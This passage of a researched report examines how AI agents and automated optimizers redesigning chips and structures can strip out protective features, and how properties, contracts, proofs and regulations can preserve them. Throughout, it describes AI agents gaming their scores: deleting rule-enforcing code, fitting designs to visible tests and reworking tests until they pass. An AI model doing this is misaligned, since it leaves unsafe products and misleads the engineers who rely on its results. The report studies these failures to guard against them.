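| Other checks | None described | "Required validity checks", which the team does not list |

Neither team describes a separate program that checks the finished layout against the design rules or requires a person to approve the new code. VPR may have internal checks, but they would be part of the program the agents are editing. A person could review some of the changes fairly quickly. For the largest circuit, the agents added only 27 lines to VPR and removed 9, though they added 640 for another circuit.

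These are research systems, and a company would still run its usual sign-off checks before making a chip. As with macro placement, those checks would cover the distance between redundant copies only if an engineer had added a rule for it.

### Rules inside the program that agents change

Engineers rely on design tools to follow certain rules. For example, Vivado preserves logic marked DONT_TOUCH, and the CERN tools keep triplicated registers a minimum distance apart. Agents that can rewrite a tool can also remove the code that enforces these rules.

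Suppose a line in a placement program rejects any move that would put two redundant copies within 10 micrometres of each other. Deleting that line would let the program shorten the wires and run slightly faster, both of which improve VPR-Evolve's score. The new program would still compile and finish its run, so it would pass every check that Wu and colleagues describe. The engineer's constraints file would still contain the minimum distance, but the program would no longer enforce it.

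This example is hypothetical, and neither team reports losing such a rule or testing a circuit that needed one. But the problem is more likely when the score includes running time. Every internal check takes time, so the program scores better without a check that never fails on the test circuit. Liu and colleagues avoided this by recording running time but leaving it out of the targets.

Agents can also add checks that improve the score. In the image-compression case, the rewritten OpenROAD undoes certain gate changes if they fail to reduce leakage or use too much of the time allowance. GoalEvolve scores both leakage and timing, so the agents had a reason to add this check.

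If a design program loses a protective rule, the omission could spread to other designs. In 17 of 19 trials, a version of VPR written for one circuit also beat the original on another. GoalEvolve's version for an encryption circuit improved timing on all seven other designs. A company would have good reason to reuse such a program, and might then leave the same protection out of many chips.

*LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis* (2026) describes a system that changes both the circuit description and the synthesis algorithm in the same loop. The system accepts a change to one region only if it improves the power, performance and area (PPA) score of the whole design. It reduced power by an average of 13% across 16 designs. If a redundant copy disappeared from such a design, engineers would have to look for the cause in both the circuit description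 and the synthesis algorithm.

### Does protection erode over many rounds?

Even a small chance of losing a feature adds up over many rounds. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of removing a backup circuit in each round, and restoring it would not improve the score. The chance of losing the circuit is 18% after 10 rounds and 81% after 82, the length of HORIZON's slowest run. This assumes the risk is the same in every round, and nobody appears to have measured that risk for hardware.

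Researchers have measured something similar in software, though this is only indirect evidence about circuits. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, had language models revise programs for ten rounds. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 43.7% of 96 programs ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with. Even when the instructions asked for stronger security, 28.6% got worse.

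The team then added a scanner that rejected any revision with new vulnerabilities of a known type. It wasn't designed to detect hidden losses, such as the deletion of a check on user input, and these occurred in 12.5% of cases without the scanner and 20.8% with it. If each figure came from 96 programs, that would be 12 cases against 20, and chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. So the scanner may not have made things worse, but there is no sign that it helped.

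Chen and colleagues had more success when they locked the protective code. Their system looks for functions with names such as "validate" and functions that check user input before it reaches a database or file. It rejects any revision that removes them, unless the agent proposes a replacement that gives the same protection. This rule, combined with tests, the scanner and a limit on the size of each change, reduced hidden losses to 2.1%. A language model decided whether the final programs had hidden problems, so the figures depend partly on its judgement.

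An earlier software study, *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), found that vulnerabilities accumulated faster in later rounds. Some revisions improved security, but subtler problems introduced later often cancelled out the gains. The code also tended to look more sophisticated after each round, which could lead developers to trust it more.

In that study, more complex programs had more vulnerabilities. This may not carry over to hardware optimization, since an agent trying to save area will often simplify the circuit. The deletions Chen and colleagues observed are more relevant, because removing a check usually makes a circuit smaller too.

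### A cryptographic card with missing protections

The closest hardware evidence comes from Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents*. They used Claude agents to move a cryptographic design from one FPGA card to another. The new card stores secret keys and has to keep them from the computer it is plugged into. The agents completed most of the 129 tasks in one or more rounds of revision, averaging 2.2. The finished card passed all 85 official test cases that its interface could run.

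The original design had four security flaws that went unnoticed for the first 7 to 13 weeks of the project. Two of them would have let a hostile computer recover a stored key. In one of these, the random number generator and the circuit that encrypts keys for storage could use the same hashing unit at the same time. In the other two flaws, the design lacked checks to reject certain malformed signatures. The official tests missed all four because they compare outputs for well-formed inputs, and those outputs were correct.

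The original design never had these protections, so the agents did not remove them. But the case shows that a design can go through many rounds of AI work and pass its tests without protections it needs. If an agent had deleted the same protections to save area, those tests would not have detected the loss either.

The agents' tests also looked stronger than they were. For each test, the agents planted faults that it had to catch. The tests for the software that controls the card caught all 402 planted faults, but this was guaranteed because the agents kept reworking each test until it caught its faults. The team then used a separate program to make 399 random changes to three circuit modules, and the existing tests caught only 76% of them. Of the 96 changes the tests missed, at least 22 affected the circuit's behaviour and at least 19 did not.

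### Missing rules and gamed tests

The two circuits that share the hashing unit were supposed to take turns, but no test checked this, so the agents could meet every stated condition without fixing the flaw. After an audit agent found it, the team added a check for exclusive access.

An agent can also pass a test for a rule without following the rule in general. Suppose a memory must correct any single flipped bit, but the test always flips bit 5. An agent that can read the test could design a smaller memory that corrects only bit 5. The test has to change, for example by flipping a random bit that the agent can't predict. Writing the rule more clearly wouldn't help, because the agent already has the right rule.

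Yu and colleagues warn that the agent in HORIZON, which sees the error messages and failed test cases from every round, could fit a circuit to those particular cases, and that existing benchmarks generally can't detect this. They don't report a confirmed example. They recommend giving agents useful feedback during the work but using hidden tests, or a separate mathematical proof, for the final score.

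*HWRE-Bench* (2026) blocks one such shortcut in advance. Agents must study a chip's layout and write a readable description of an equivalent circuit. An agent could extract the list of gates from the layout and submit it almost unchanged. That list would be equivalent to the chip but wouldn't show that the agent had understood the chip, so it scores zero.

Both problems existed before language models, as the simulated hide-and-seek games showed. Dharna and colleagues argue that models trained on internet-scale data haven't solved them and can make them worse.

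### Can agents recognize what a part is for?

Unlike a topology optimizer, a language model can read a note to keep one strut in case another breaks. It may also recognize safety features such as a voter or a parity bit without a note. *HWRE-Bench* provides some evidence that agents can understand unfamiliar hardware. In a pilot with two agents and 148 attempts, the agents wrote their own programs to extract circuits from layouts and corrected errors in them. Disguising a circuit without changing its function did not slow them down.

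Park and colleagues tested more directly whether agents notice missing protection. During the project, agents had found all four original flaws even though every test passed. The team then gave the original code to new agents of the same model, without any record of those findings. In a separate test, the team planted one-line changes that weakened a protection in the new design but left its normal outputs correct.

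| What the reviewing agents received | Key-storage flaws found | Signature-check flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Original design, with the flawed part named | Both in all 27 sessions | Both in all 27 sessions |
| Whole original design, with a plain request | 6 of 6 and 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 and 1 of 6 |
| Whole original design, with its intended guarantees | 5 of 6 and 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 and 6 of 6 |
| New design with a planted change, with the flawed part named | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

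The second and third rows suggest that agents are better at finding missing protection when someone tells them what the design is supposed to guarantee. But the stated guarantees also pointed to the flawed parts, so agents may have done better because they knew where to look. There were also only six sessions of each kind.

The planted changes come closest to testing erosion, because each one weakened a protection the design already had. The agents found every change in the signature checks but missed most of those in the key storage. Formal checks, which use mathematical proof to look for violations of a stated rule, caught all of them, although the team had added one of these checks specially for the experiment.

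Park and colleagues suggest that the position of the comments may explain part of the difference. In the key-storage code, the comment stating the rule was 13 to 59 lines away from the planted change. Three of the four changes to the signature checks were right next to such a comment. If this is the reason, engineers could make protections easier to recognize by explaining each one beside its code. The team did not test this explanation, and the two kinds of flaw may also have differed in difficulty.

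These agents were looking for flaws, but an agent told to save area has a reason to remove a spare copy even if it understands what the copy is for. There appears to be no published experiment in which an agent has to shrink a triplicated circuit, with or without being told why the copies exist.

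## How can a protective property be written so that it survives redesign?

Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to shrink a triplicated circuit without losing its protection. The engineer could specify the part ("keep three copies"), its function ("mask a faulty copy") or the outcome under failure ("the output stays correct if any one copy gives any value"). Specifying the outcome is usually best because it rules out circuits that keep their copies but lose the protection, and it allows smaller circuits that protect equally well. However, it covers only the faults the engineer thought to include, and someone has to check it again after every change.

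### The part, its function and the outcome

An optimizer can keep three redundant copies and still remove the protection they provide. It can connect them to one reset line, as happened in the LEON2-FT processor, or replace the majority voter with an OR gate, which is smaller but passes on a wrong 1 from any single copy.

A rule that names parts also depends on finding those parts again after a redesign. Beltrame found that the names in a netlist are usually not enough to show which three flip-flops form a triplet. A synthesis tool may also rebuild part of one voter from other gates, leaving one flip-flop in the triplet with different inputs from the other two. His program therefore had to identify the flip-flops that always receive the same value.

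The wording "mask a faulty copy" excludes the OR gate, but it would allow a copy to stay wrong until a second fault defeats the vote, as in Johnson's example of the three counters. It also assumes that the design has copies, although other methods can give the same protection.

Specifying the outcome lets the optimizer remove unnecessary parts. In *Verification-guided Voter Minimization in Triple-Modular Redundant Circuits*, Burlyaev, Fradet and Girault started with circuits that had a voter after every memory cell. They then removed each voter they could prove unnecessary, assuming at most one bit flips in any 100 clock cycles.

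| Circuit | Voters at the start | Voters needed | Hardware saved | Gain in clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelined multiplier | 121 | 0 | 21.7% | 17.4% |
| b08, a pattern detector | 21 | 0 | 55.4% | 23.4% |
| b03, a resource arbiter | 30 | 17 | 3.0% | 33.6% |
| b09, a serial converter | 28 | 20 | 3.3% | 6.3% |

All of these circuits keep three copies and the voters at their outputs. The multiplier needs no other voters because it has no feedback loops, so a wrong value moves through it and disappears. A rule to keep every voter would have prevented these savings without making the circuits any safer against the specified faults.

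Burlyaev and Fradet's *Formal Verification of Automatic Circuit Transformations for Fault-Tolerance* goes further with a method that doesn't need three copies of the main circuit. The circuit does each calculation twice in a row and compares the results. If they differ, it returns to a saved state and calculates again. This takes much less hardware than triplication but about twice as many clock cycles. For the protective property to allow this method, the engineer has to write it as an outcome that doesn't mention copies, such as "the output stays correct if any one gate briefly gives a wrong value".

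The engineer also has to state how often faults may occur. Burlyaev and Fradet proved that triplication with voters tolerates a fault every second cycle, while the repeated calculation needs at least ten cycles from one fault to the next. If faults come every five cycles, only the triplicated circuit is protected.

### The general form

Most protective outcomes can be written in this form:

for every condition e in E and every fault d in D, the design's behaviour satisfies P

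E is the set of operating conditions, such as inputs, loads and temperatures. D is the set of faults, including "no fault", and P is what must remain true.

For the triplicated circuit, E contains all possible inputs. D contains the case where nothing is wrong and every case where one copy gives an arbitrary value. P requires the output to equal the correct value x. If the third copy gives y, the voter calculates:

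xx + xy + xy

If x is 1, the first term is 1, so the output is 1. If x is 0, every term is 0, so the output is 0. So the output is x whatever y is, and the same holds if the fault is in either of the other copies. If a synthesis tool has merged the copies, the output is y, which violates P whenever y differs from x. Equivalence checking uses the same formula with only "no fault" in D, so both circuits pass.

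For a structure, E could contain the loads, D could contain the intact structure and every version with one member missing, and P could require every remaining member to stay within its strength. If five equal bars share a load and each can hold 22% of it, the design passes the intact case but fails the other five, where each remaining bar must hold 25%. A structure with 100 members and 12 loads has 1,212 cases to check.

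D should be a rule for finding faults rather than a fixed list. If the list includes "member 17 missing" and the optimizer replaces member 17 with two new members, that case no longer refers to anything in the design. The rule "any one member of the current design missing" still applies. But the engineer has to define what counts as a member, since an optimizer can otherwise meet the rule with a bundle of thin bars that one collision would break together.

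### What happens when E or D is incomplete

The result for b08 depends on restricting E so that a start signal arrives every 18 cycles. The circuit then needs no internal voters, because each start overwrites any wrong values. Without that assumption, Burlyaev and colleagues could not remove any of the 21 voters. The voter-free circuit would pass every test that sends the signal on time, but it could lose its protection in a product that doesn't.

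D can be too small in several ways. *Assessing Triple Modular Redundancy for Wide-Link, Low-Latency NoC Routers* (2026) compares three triplicated versions of a router that passes data between parts of a chip. The version with the coarsest triplication could correct a first fault, but with two faults it failed much more often than the others, which a list of single faults would not have revealed. The time between the faults made almost no difference. The first wrong value probably stayed inside the circuit until the second one arrived.

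D may also leave out the protective mechanism. *SAT-based Formal Fault-Resistance Verification of Cryptographic Circuits* (2023) defines a fault by its place, time and effect, which can be to force a signal to 0, force it to 1 or flip it. Its method also excludes faults in a set of gates that usually contains the circuits that detect or correct errors. That is reasonable if engineers protect those circuits in some other way, but otherwise a proof could cover every fault except one in the voter.

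A proof for one type of chip may not apply to another. Burlyaev and colleagues considered only flipped memory cells and used an FPGA whose configuration memory is immune to such errors. On chips like those that Cannon and colleagues exposed to neutrons, D would also have to include configuration bits. In a later version of the method, Fradet and Girault also considered brief glitches in the logic between memory cells, which can corrupt several cells at once.

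A structural safety requirement written as a list of missing members doesn't cover partial damage, which Dou and Stolpe found can be worse than complete removal in some models.

A search tends to make these omissions worse, because it favours designs that do well on the listed faults and save material everywhere else. Designers can sometimes fix an omission by limiting the design as well as testing it. For example, when topology optimization tests a design by removing cubes of material, a strut may lie where four cubes meet, so that no single cube cuts completely through it. But if struts are at most half a cube thick and the cubes overlap, with a new one starting every half-width, some cube will cut completely through each strut wherever it lies. This takes about eight times as many cubes.

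### Where to enforce the property

Engineers can build the property into the way they represent designs, impose it as a hard constraint, penalize violations in the score, or check for it independently after the search.

| Method | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Building a language or program that excludes unsafe designs | A later tool changes the design outside that representation |
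| Hard constraint | Testing every candidate against every fault | Someone restates the problem and leaves the constraint out |
| Penalty | Finding a suitable weight | Removing the protection saves more than the penalty costs |
| Independent check | Redoing work when a finished design fails | The checker has gaps of its own |

Burlyaev and Fradet describe circuits in a small language in which every feedback loop must contain a memory cell. Thompson's tone discriminator relied on loops without memory cells, so it cannot be written in this language. An engineer could protect redundancy in the same way by letting the optimizer edit only a single-copy circuit and having a fixed program triplicate the result. No edit could then delete a copy, but a synthesis tool might still merge the copies afterwards. Burlyaev and colleagues add voters at the level of individual gates, partly because it is easier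 to stop tools from undoing the work at that late stage. They also turned off the synthesis tool's optimizations in their tests.

A representation can have loopholes too, such as the partly dense elements in topology optimization. *Gradient-free neural topology optimization* (2024) describes an attempt to design a part that resists fracture when stretched by a set distance. One optimizer lowered the density throughout the part, which made it softer and reduced the stress in it. But nobody could make that design from solid material.

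A hard constraint rejects any design that violates the property, however good its score. But if all the early designs violate it, the search gets no information about which ones are closer to meeting it. The optimizer must also be unable to change the code that enforces the constraint.

A penalty does give the search this information. The program might minimize:

area + w × (number of faults that cause a wrong output)

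Suppose a backup circuit takes up 300 units of area and masks 10 faults, and the program adds a penalty of w for each unmasked fault. If w is 20, deleting the backup saves 300 units and adds a penalty of 200, so the score improves. If w is 40, the penalty is 400 and the backup stays. But if a later version needs a backup of 500 units to mask the same 10 faults, the program will delete it even with w at 40. The engineer can use a penalty to guide the search and then require the final design to have no unmasked faults.

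An independent check can catch errors introduced by any of the tools that ran before it. But it can come late, as the radiation tests did for the LEON2-FT. Beltrame also points out that a formal check covers only the properties that engineers have defined. Combining the methods is therefore safer. For example, engineers can triplicate the circuit with a fixed program and then check the netlist with different software.

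### Assume-guarantee contracts

A component's protection often depends on what surrounds it. An assume-guarantee contract states the conditions a component's environment must meet and what the component must deliver under those conditions (Incer Romeo, 2022, *The Algebra of Contracts*). The monograph *Contracts for System Design* defines a contract more generally as a pair of sets, one containing the correct implementations and the other the permitted environments (Formal Methods Europe, 2020, *book review contracts for system design*).

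The contract for b08 could be:

- **Assumption:** a start signal arrives every 18 cycles, and at most one bit flips in any 100 cycles.
- **Guarantee:** the output is correct.

Suppose another team redesigns the controller that sends the start signal and makes it pause between tasks to save power. Both circuits may still pass their own tests, but a wrong value in b08 could now remain until a second fault hits another copy. If the controller's contract guarantees a start every 18 cycles, the new controller violates it, and the team finds the problem before combining the two circuits.

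Contracts also give a rule for replacing a component. The new version must work in every environment the old contract allowed and deliver at least what it guaranteed. A smaller version of b08 that needs a start signal every 10 cycles would break this rule, even if it were otherwise better.

A contract written as "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds" is automatically true whenever the assumption is false. An optimizer that can change both the component and its surroundings could therefore meet the contract by making the assumption false, for example by stopping the start signal. To prevent this, engineers should require the environment to satisfy the assumption.

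Burlyaev and Fradet's proofs show how one component's guarantee can impose a requirement on the next. A glitch can occur on an output wire after the last voter, where the circuit can no longer correct it, so the circuit has three copies of each output and guarantees only that at least two of the three are correct. The next circuit must take its own majority vote. If an optimizer redesigns that next circuit to read only one of the three wires, the protection is lost, even though the triplicated circuit still meets its guarantee.

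### Proofs with faults included

To prove that a property holds under faults, engineers have to include the faults in the mathematical model of the circuit. Burlyaev and colleagues do this by giving every signal one of four values: a correct 0, a correct 1, a wrong 0 or a wrong 1. For each voter they want to remove, their program:

1. finds all the states the circuit can reach in normal operation;
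2. removes the voter and flips each memory cell in each of those states;
3. runs the circuit forward and checks whether any wrong value remains.

The voter is unnecessary if no error remains. If an error does remain, the program normally puts the voter back, but it can leave the voter out if it proves that the error never reaches an output while another circuit is reading that output. For one multiplier, this extra step reduced the number of voters from 19 to 8.

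The method is exact, but the number of states grows quickly, so it could handle circuits of only about 100 memory cells, while the LEON2-FT has 19,218. Beltrame's program can check a processor of that size because it tests a simpler and stricter property, that no single flipped bit changes the next value of any other flip-flop. It would therefore flag the voter-free multiplier, where a wrong value passes through several cells before it disappears. An engineer may have to accept some unnecessary voters so that the check can finish.

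Burlyaev and Fradet prove that their triplication program is correct for every circuit, so they don't have to check each circuit separately. In their model, a glitch can start at any gate or memory cell. Some gates block it (for example, an AND gate whose other input is 0), but a memory cell that receives it may store either 0 or 1. The proof's two main steps show that one glitch can corrupt only one of the three copies, and that the voters restore that copy in the next cycle if no new glitch occurs. Together, these steps prove that the circuit can tolerate a glitch every second cycle for as long as it runs.

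The proof covers all circuits, so an optimizer can change the single-copy circuit any number of times without a new proof, as long as the same program triplicates each version. The proof does not cover the later steps that place the copies on the chip. If two copies are so close together that one particle disturbs both, the fault is outside D.

Such proofs used to take a lot of work. The proof for the repeated-calculation method took 7,000 lines, on top of 5,000 lines of shared definitions, and about five months of one person's time. It exposed some imprecise points, such as how the control circuit connects to the rest, but no real errors in the method.

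### Tests the optimizer never sees

Many designs are too large or complicated for a proof. For these, engineers can hold out some of the tests and use them only on the finished design. An optimizer can't adapt a design to faults that never affect its score. Hederberg and Thore did something similar by testing their finished beams with damage on a finer grid.

Suppose a design survives 300 faults chosen at random. If 1% of all possible faults were fatal, the design would have had only about a 5% chance of surviving all 300, so the engineer can be fairly confident that the true share is lower. But if only one fault in 10,000 is fatal, 300 random tests will miss it 97% of the time. Held-out tests are therefore much better at showing that a design has adapted to the listed faults than at finding one rare weakness.

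Held-out tests also lose their value if a company keeps generating designs until one passes, because the tests then become part of the search. If each unsafe design has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. Choosing new faults for each test keeps the optimizer from learning particular ones, but an unsafe design can still pass by luck.

Hidden tests can also miss a lot on their first use. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.8 fix 500 real software problems. Its fixes passed the hidden tests for 85% of the problems. Other AI programs then looked for inputs on which each fix behaved differently from the one the developers had accepted. For only 58.2% of the problems did a fix pass the tests and show no difference in this search. Some of the differences may have been harmless, but many fixes that passed were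 probably wrong in situations the tests did not cover.

### Recording the reasons

An engineer who finds a seemingly useless part can't tell from the design alone whether it is protective or left over from an old version. A short record can help, if it names the fault that the part guards against, the property that depends on it and the check that should fail without it. For example:

> This voter corrects a flipped bit before a second one can occur. It is needed because the start signal may be late. Without it, the two-fault test should fail.

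The last sentence is useful because anyone can test it by deleting the voter from a copy of the design and running the checks. If the two-fault test fails, the record is right. If everything passes, either the voter is unnecessary or the checks don't cover its purpose, and the engineer should find out which before removing it. Ma and colleagues test their specifications in a similar way, requiring each one to reject the original faulty program and most versions of the corrected program with one small error added.

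The record also helps engineers decide when they can remove a protection because the reason for it is gone. If a new controller guarantees a regular start signal, the voter in the example may no longer be necessary. If the rule were only "do not remove", engineers would have to keep the voter anyway, and someone who needed the space might eventually ignore the rule.

Records are useful to people and AI agents, but they can't replace the check. They can be wrong or go out of date, and an optimizer that works only from a score can't use them.

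### AI-written proofs

AI has made proofs much easier to write. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that this work suits language models because a proof is hard to find but easy for a computer to check, so the checker rejects any wrong proof a model proposes. Proofs can now be very large. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) mentions Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of that theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Proofs of circuit protection that once took months may therefore become routine.

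A proof checker can't establish whether the theorem states the right property. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a function called "inc" that subtracts 1 from a number. The function is provably correct if the specification requires only that it take a whole number and return a whole number. An equivalence proof that assumes no faults has the same weakness, because it can hold even when the redesign has removed protection against faults.

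AI agents have also written a version of zlib, a widely used compression program, and proved it correct in Lean. The main theorem, shown in the slides of Lean (2026), is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. Two programs that leave the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but they could hardly pass zlib's test suite, as the agents' version did.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes using an AI agent to attack an earlier version of this program with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it did find two problems outside what the proofs covered. One was a crash in a part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about, and the other was a serious memory error in the Lean software that every such program relies on.

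Proof checkers can have bugs too. Trail of Bits found one, since fixed, that made Lean accept a false proof of Fermat's theorem. Engineers can reduce this risk by running a proof through several independently written checkers, and Lean's slides list at least four. A wrong or incomplete specification is probably a greater danger, because every checker will accept a valid proof that the design meets it.

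Ma and colleagues found that giving an AI a correct formal specification raised the share of problems it solved from 85% to about 95%. There was no improvement when the AI had to write its own. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and the rest failed mostly because they covered only part of the required behaviour. If a specification omits a protection, an optimizer could remove that protection without violating the specification.

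Papers disagree somewhat about how long this difficulty will last. *Specula* (2026) describes AI agents that write and check specifications for system software without human help, and argues that this process can be reliable even though the agents make mistakes. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that AI has made proofs and designs easier to produce but has not by itself made them easier to trust, and that computer-checked proofs have become essential for work at the speed AI allows.

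Circuit protection may be easier to specify than the software in Ma and colleagues' study, because engineers can use the same statement for many designs. "The output stays correct after any one flipped bit" applies to both a processor and a multiplier. Deciding whether single flipped bits are the right faults to consider is harder, because that depends on radiation, the chip's layout and how the product will be used. An AI agent can't answer that question with a proof and would need measurements.

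### Properties that are hard to state formally

Some protective properties, such as ease of inspection, don't fit the general form well. A bridge inspector has to be able to reach a weld, see it clearly and recognize a crack. An engineer could require every weld to be within 60 centimetres of an opening, but an optimizer might then put the opening where a person can't fit or block the view of the weld with a strut. Rules about body size, lighting and lines of sight would help, but they would probably still miss some cases that only an inspector would notice.

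Inspection also affects which faults belong in D. Aircraft designers decide how much damage a structure must survive based partly on how far a crack could grow between inspections. If a redesign hides a joint, cracks there may grow for longer before anyone finds them. The structure would then have to survive more damage, but an optimizer using the old damage cases would not account for this.

A circuit or structure that engineers can understand is also safer in ways that are hard to measure. Engineers can predict how it will behave in situations nobody tested, and repair it without causing new problems. The number of gates or struts is a rough measure of how hard a design is to understand, but even a small design can be very hard, as Thompson's 32-cell circuit was.

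Safety factors exist partly to cover unknown faults, which by definition can't be in D. No calculation can show that a factor of 1.5 is enough for a failure mechanism that nobody has discovered. Engineers choose such numbers largely from experience with earlier designs, which may be a poor guide if an optimizer has produced something very different.

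## Who checks a redesigned system, and against what rules?

In most industries, a regulator or someone it has authorized checks a safety-critical design before people use it. The main rules for aircraft, buildings and electronics state what the product must withstand, and they apply equally to designs by engineers and by optimizers. But some of the protection in aircraft and buildings comes from engineers' habits, which the rules don't require.

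### Damage tolerance in large aircraft

The US rule for large aircraft is section 25.571 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Damage—tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure*. In its 2010 version, manufacturers must show that fatigue, corrosion, manufacturing defects and accidental damage won't cause a catastrophic failure during the aircraft's operational life. Engineers call this approach damage tolerance. They assume that the structure may crack, and make sure that the rest can carry the load until someone finds the damage. The manufacturer has to:

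1. identify the parts whose failure could destroy the aircraft;
2. determine where and how each is likely to suffer damage;
3. work out how fast the damage will grow, using calculations backed by tests;
4. show that the damaged structure can still carry the highest loads expected in service;
5. schedule inspections that will find the damage in time.

The aircraft must also be able to complete its flight after certain sudden events, such as hitting a four-pound bird at cruising speed. For these events, the manufacturer may ignore the swing in load when a part snaps. An older rule accounted for the swing by multiplying the load by 1.15, according to a US Air Force bulletin posted by Dayton Aerospace. In the earlier example of five elastic bars, the swing increases the load by up to 20%.

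The current rule doesn't require a second load path. The FAA's guidance on the rule, *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), advises manufacturers to give multiple load paths "high priority" but also accepts single ones.

### A redesigned tail approved on old tests

The rule dates from 1978 and was partly a response to a redesign that Boeing's engineers had made without an optimizer. According to the FAA's *Boeing 707-300*, Boeing had shown in tests that the horizontal stabilizer on early 707s, the small wing at the tail, was fail-safe. Its rear spar had two chords, the strips along the top and bottom that carry most of the bending load, and the stabilizer could survive losing the upper one.

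For the 707-300, Boeing enlarged the stabilizer and added a third chord as a backup. Flight tests then showed that the new stabilizer twisted too easily, so Boeing replaced part of its upper aluminium skin with stainless steel. Boeing considered its tests of the old stabilizer representative of the new one and used calculations to show that the two lower attachments would hold if the upper one failed. The FAA accepted this. Britain's Accidents Investigation Branch (AIB), in findings republished in 2022, noted that nobody had tested the new stabilizer for fatigue before certification.

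The stiff steel put extra load on nearby fasteners. A crack started at a fastener hole about 36 centimetres from the attachment, a location Boeing had not analysed. On 14 May 1977, the right stabilizer broke off a cargo aircraft approaching Lusaka in Zambia, and all six people on board died. Inspectors found similar cracks in 7% of the 707-300s in service. When engineers cut the top chord of another stabilizer and loaded it, the whole spar broke at roughly the load the aircraft had been carrying, so the structure was not fail-safe even with the third chord in place.

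A change-impact analysis lists each change and the earlier evidence that depended on what it altered. For this stabilizer, it could have looked like this:

| Change | Evidence that no longer applied | What engineers needed to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Larger stabilizer | Load tests on the smaller one | Strength under the higher loads |
| Third chord | Tests of a two-chord spar with one chord broken | The three-chord spar with one chord broken |
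| Steel in the skin | Fatigue results for an all-aluminium skin | Fatigue life, and where cracks start |

The steel plate would have been the easiest to overlook because it seemed a pure improvement. An optimizer that stiffens one part of a structure can likewise move load to another part that the existing damage cases don't cover.

Before 1978, manufacturers could show either that a structure was fail-safe or that it wouldn't crack during its service life. A rule introduced that year required them to study how damage would grow and to plan inspections. The Lusaka crack took about 3,500 flights to grow across the exposed surface of the chord. After the accident, the FAA required inspections every 375 flights. Inspections at that interval would have given mechanics about nine chances to find the crack.

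The FAA later extended the rule to widespread fatigue, in which many places crack at about the same time, for reasons given in Federal Register (1998). Such cracking can defeat redundancy, because the neighbouring parts may already be cracked when one breaks. An optimizer that evens out the stress could make widespread fatigue more likely, since equally stressed parts tend to wear out together. The FAA's *Damage Tolerance Data for Repairs and Alterations* (2007) also requires holders of design approvals to give airlines damage-tolerance data for later repairs and alterations.

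### Removing a column from a building

Britain's rule for buildings followed the collapse of Ronan Point, a 22-storey block of flats in east London built from large concrete panels. According to the London Museum's *Built to fail*, a fairly small gas explosion on the 18th floor on 16 May 1968 brought down a corner of the tower and killed five people. The official inquiry found that most designers of tall panel blocks had not considered progressive collapse, in which one failure causes the next (Building's *What went wrong and why*).

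In 1970 the government required taller buildings to survive the loss of a part, with any collapse limited to 750 square feet (70 square metres) and three storeys. If losing a part would do more damage than that, the part had to withstand an extra pressure of 5 pounds per square inch, or about 3.5 tonnes per square metre.

The Scottish Government's *Building Standards technical handbook 2017* (2017) describes a current version of the check for one class of building. In their calculations, engineers remove each supporting column, each beam that supports a column, and each length of load-bearing wall, one at a time on every storey. The building must stay stable after each removal, and the floor area at risk of collapse on any storey must not exceed 15% of that storey or 100 square metres, whichever is less. The collapse must not spread beyond the adjacent storeys. A ten-storey building with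 30 columns on each storey needs 300 removals for its columns alone. Engineers can avoid this analysis by tying the floors, columns and walls together in a prescribed way.

The check applies regardless of what destroyed the column, so it covers both explosions and vehicle collisions. But it removes only one column at a time, so an optimizer could satisfy it with pairs of thin columns, like the bundles of bars that Fairclough and colleagues found.

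When an existing building is altered, someone has to decide how much of it to check again. In *Building regulations determination 45 1 225*, someone adding a storey argued that the collapse requirement did not apply to the work, but accepted that the extra storey could increase the risk and designed the new floor to meet the guidance anyway. A new storey adds weight to the columns below, so a check of the new floor alone could miss a column that can no longer take on the load of the column next to it if that one fails.

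### Failures shared by redundant electronics

Two international standards deal with common-mode failures in electronics. IEC 61508 applies to safety-related control systems in general, and ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles. Where a vehicle's safety depends on redundancy, ISO 26262 requires a dependent-failure analysis, in which engineers look for anything the redundant copies share, such as a power supply or clock, and for ways a fault could spread between them. Such an analysis should have found the shared reset lines in the LEON2-FT processor.

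IEC 61508 uses a number called β for the share of a channel's failures that also disable the other channels. Suppose two identical channels each have a probability q of being out of action when needed. The probability that both are out is roughly:

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If q is 0.1% and the channels are fully independent, both fail together one time in a million. With β at 2%, both fail about 21 times in a million, and with β at 10%, about 101 times. If a placement program moved the two channels closer together and raised β from 2% to 10%, the risk of both failing would be almost five times as high, although the parts list would be the same.

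IEC 61508 also has special requirements for redundant channels on one chip, including separate physical blocks with enough distance between them. A company that follows these requirements has to give its placement software a spacing rule.

Regulators accept a guidance document called DO-254 for aircraft electronics. It sorts hardware into five levels by how serious a failure would be. Engineers must trace each requirement to the circuit and to the tests that verify it. At the top two levels, someone other than the designer must do the verification, and the company must also do extra analysis. One accepted method for this analysis is to measure whether the tests exercised every element of the circuit. This can draw attention to protective logic that ordinary tests never activate. But if nobody wrote down a requirement for that logic, engineers could think it should be deleted.

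### Qualifying a tool or checking its output

A company can rely on a design tool in two ways. It can collect evidence that the tool works correctly, called tool qualification, or it can independently check what the tool produces. ISO 26262 bases the choice on two questions:

| Could a fault in the tool introduce a dangerous error or fail to detect one? | Likelihood that another step would prevent or catch the error | Is qualification necessary? |
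|---|---|---|
| No | Does not matter | No |
| Yes | High | No |
| Yes | Medium | Yes |
| Yes | Low | Yes, generally with stronger evidence |

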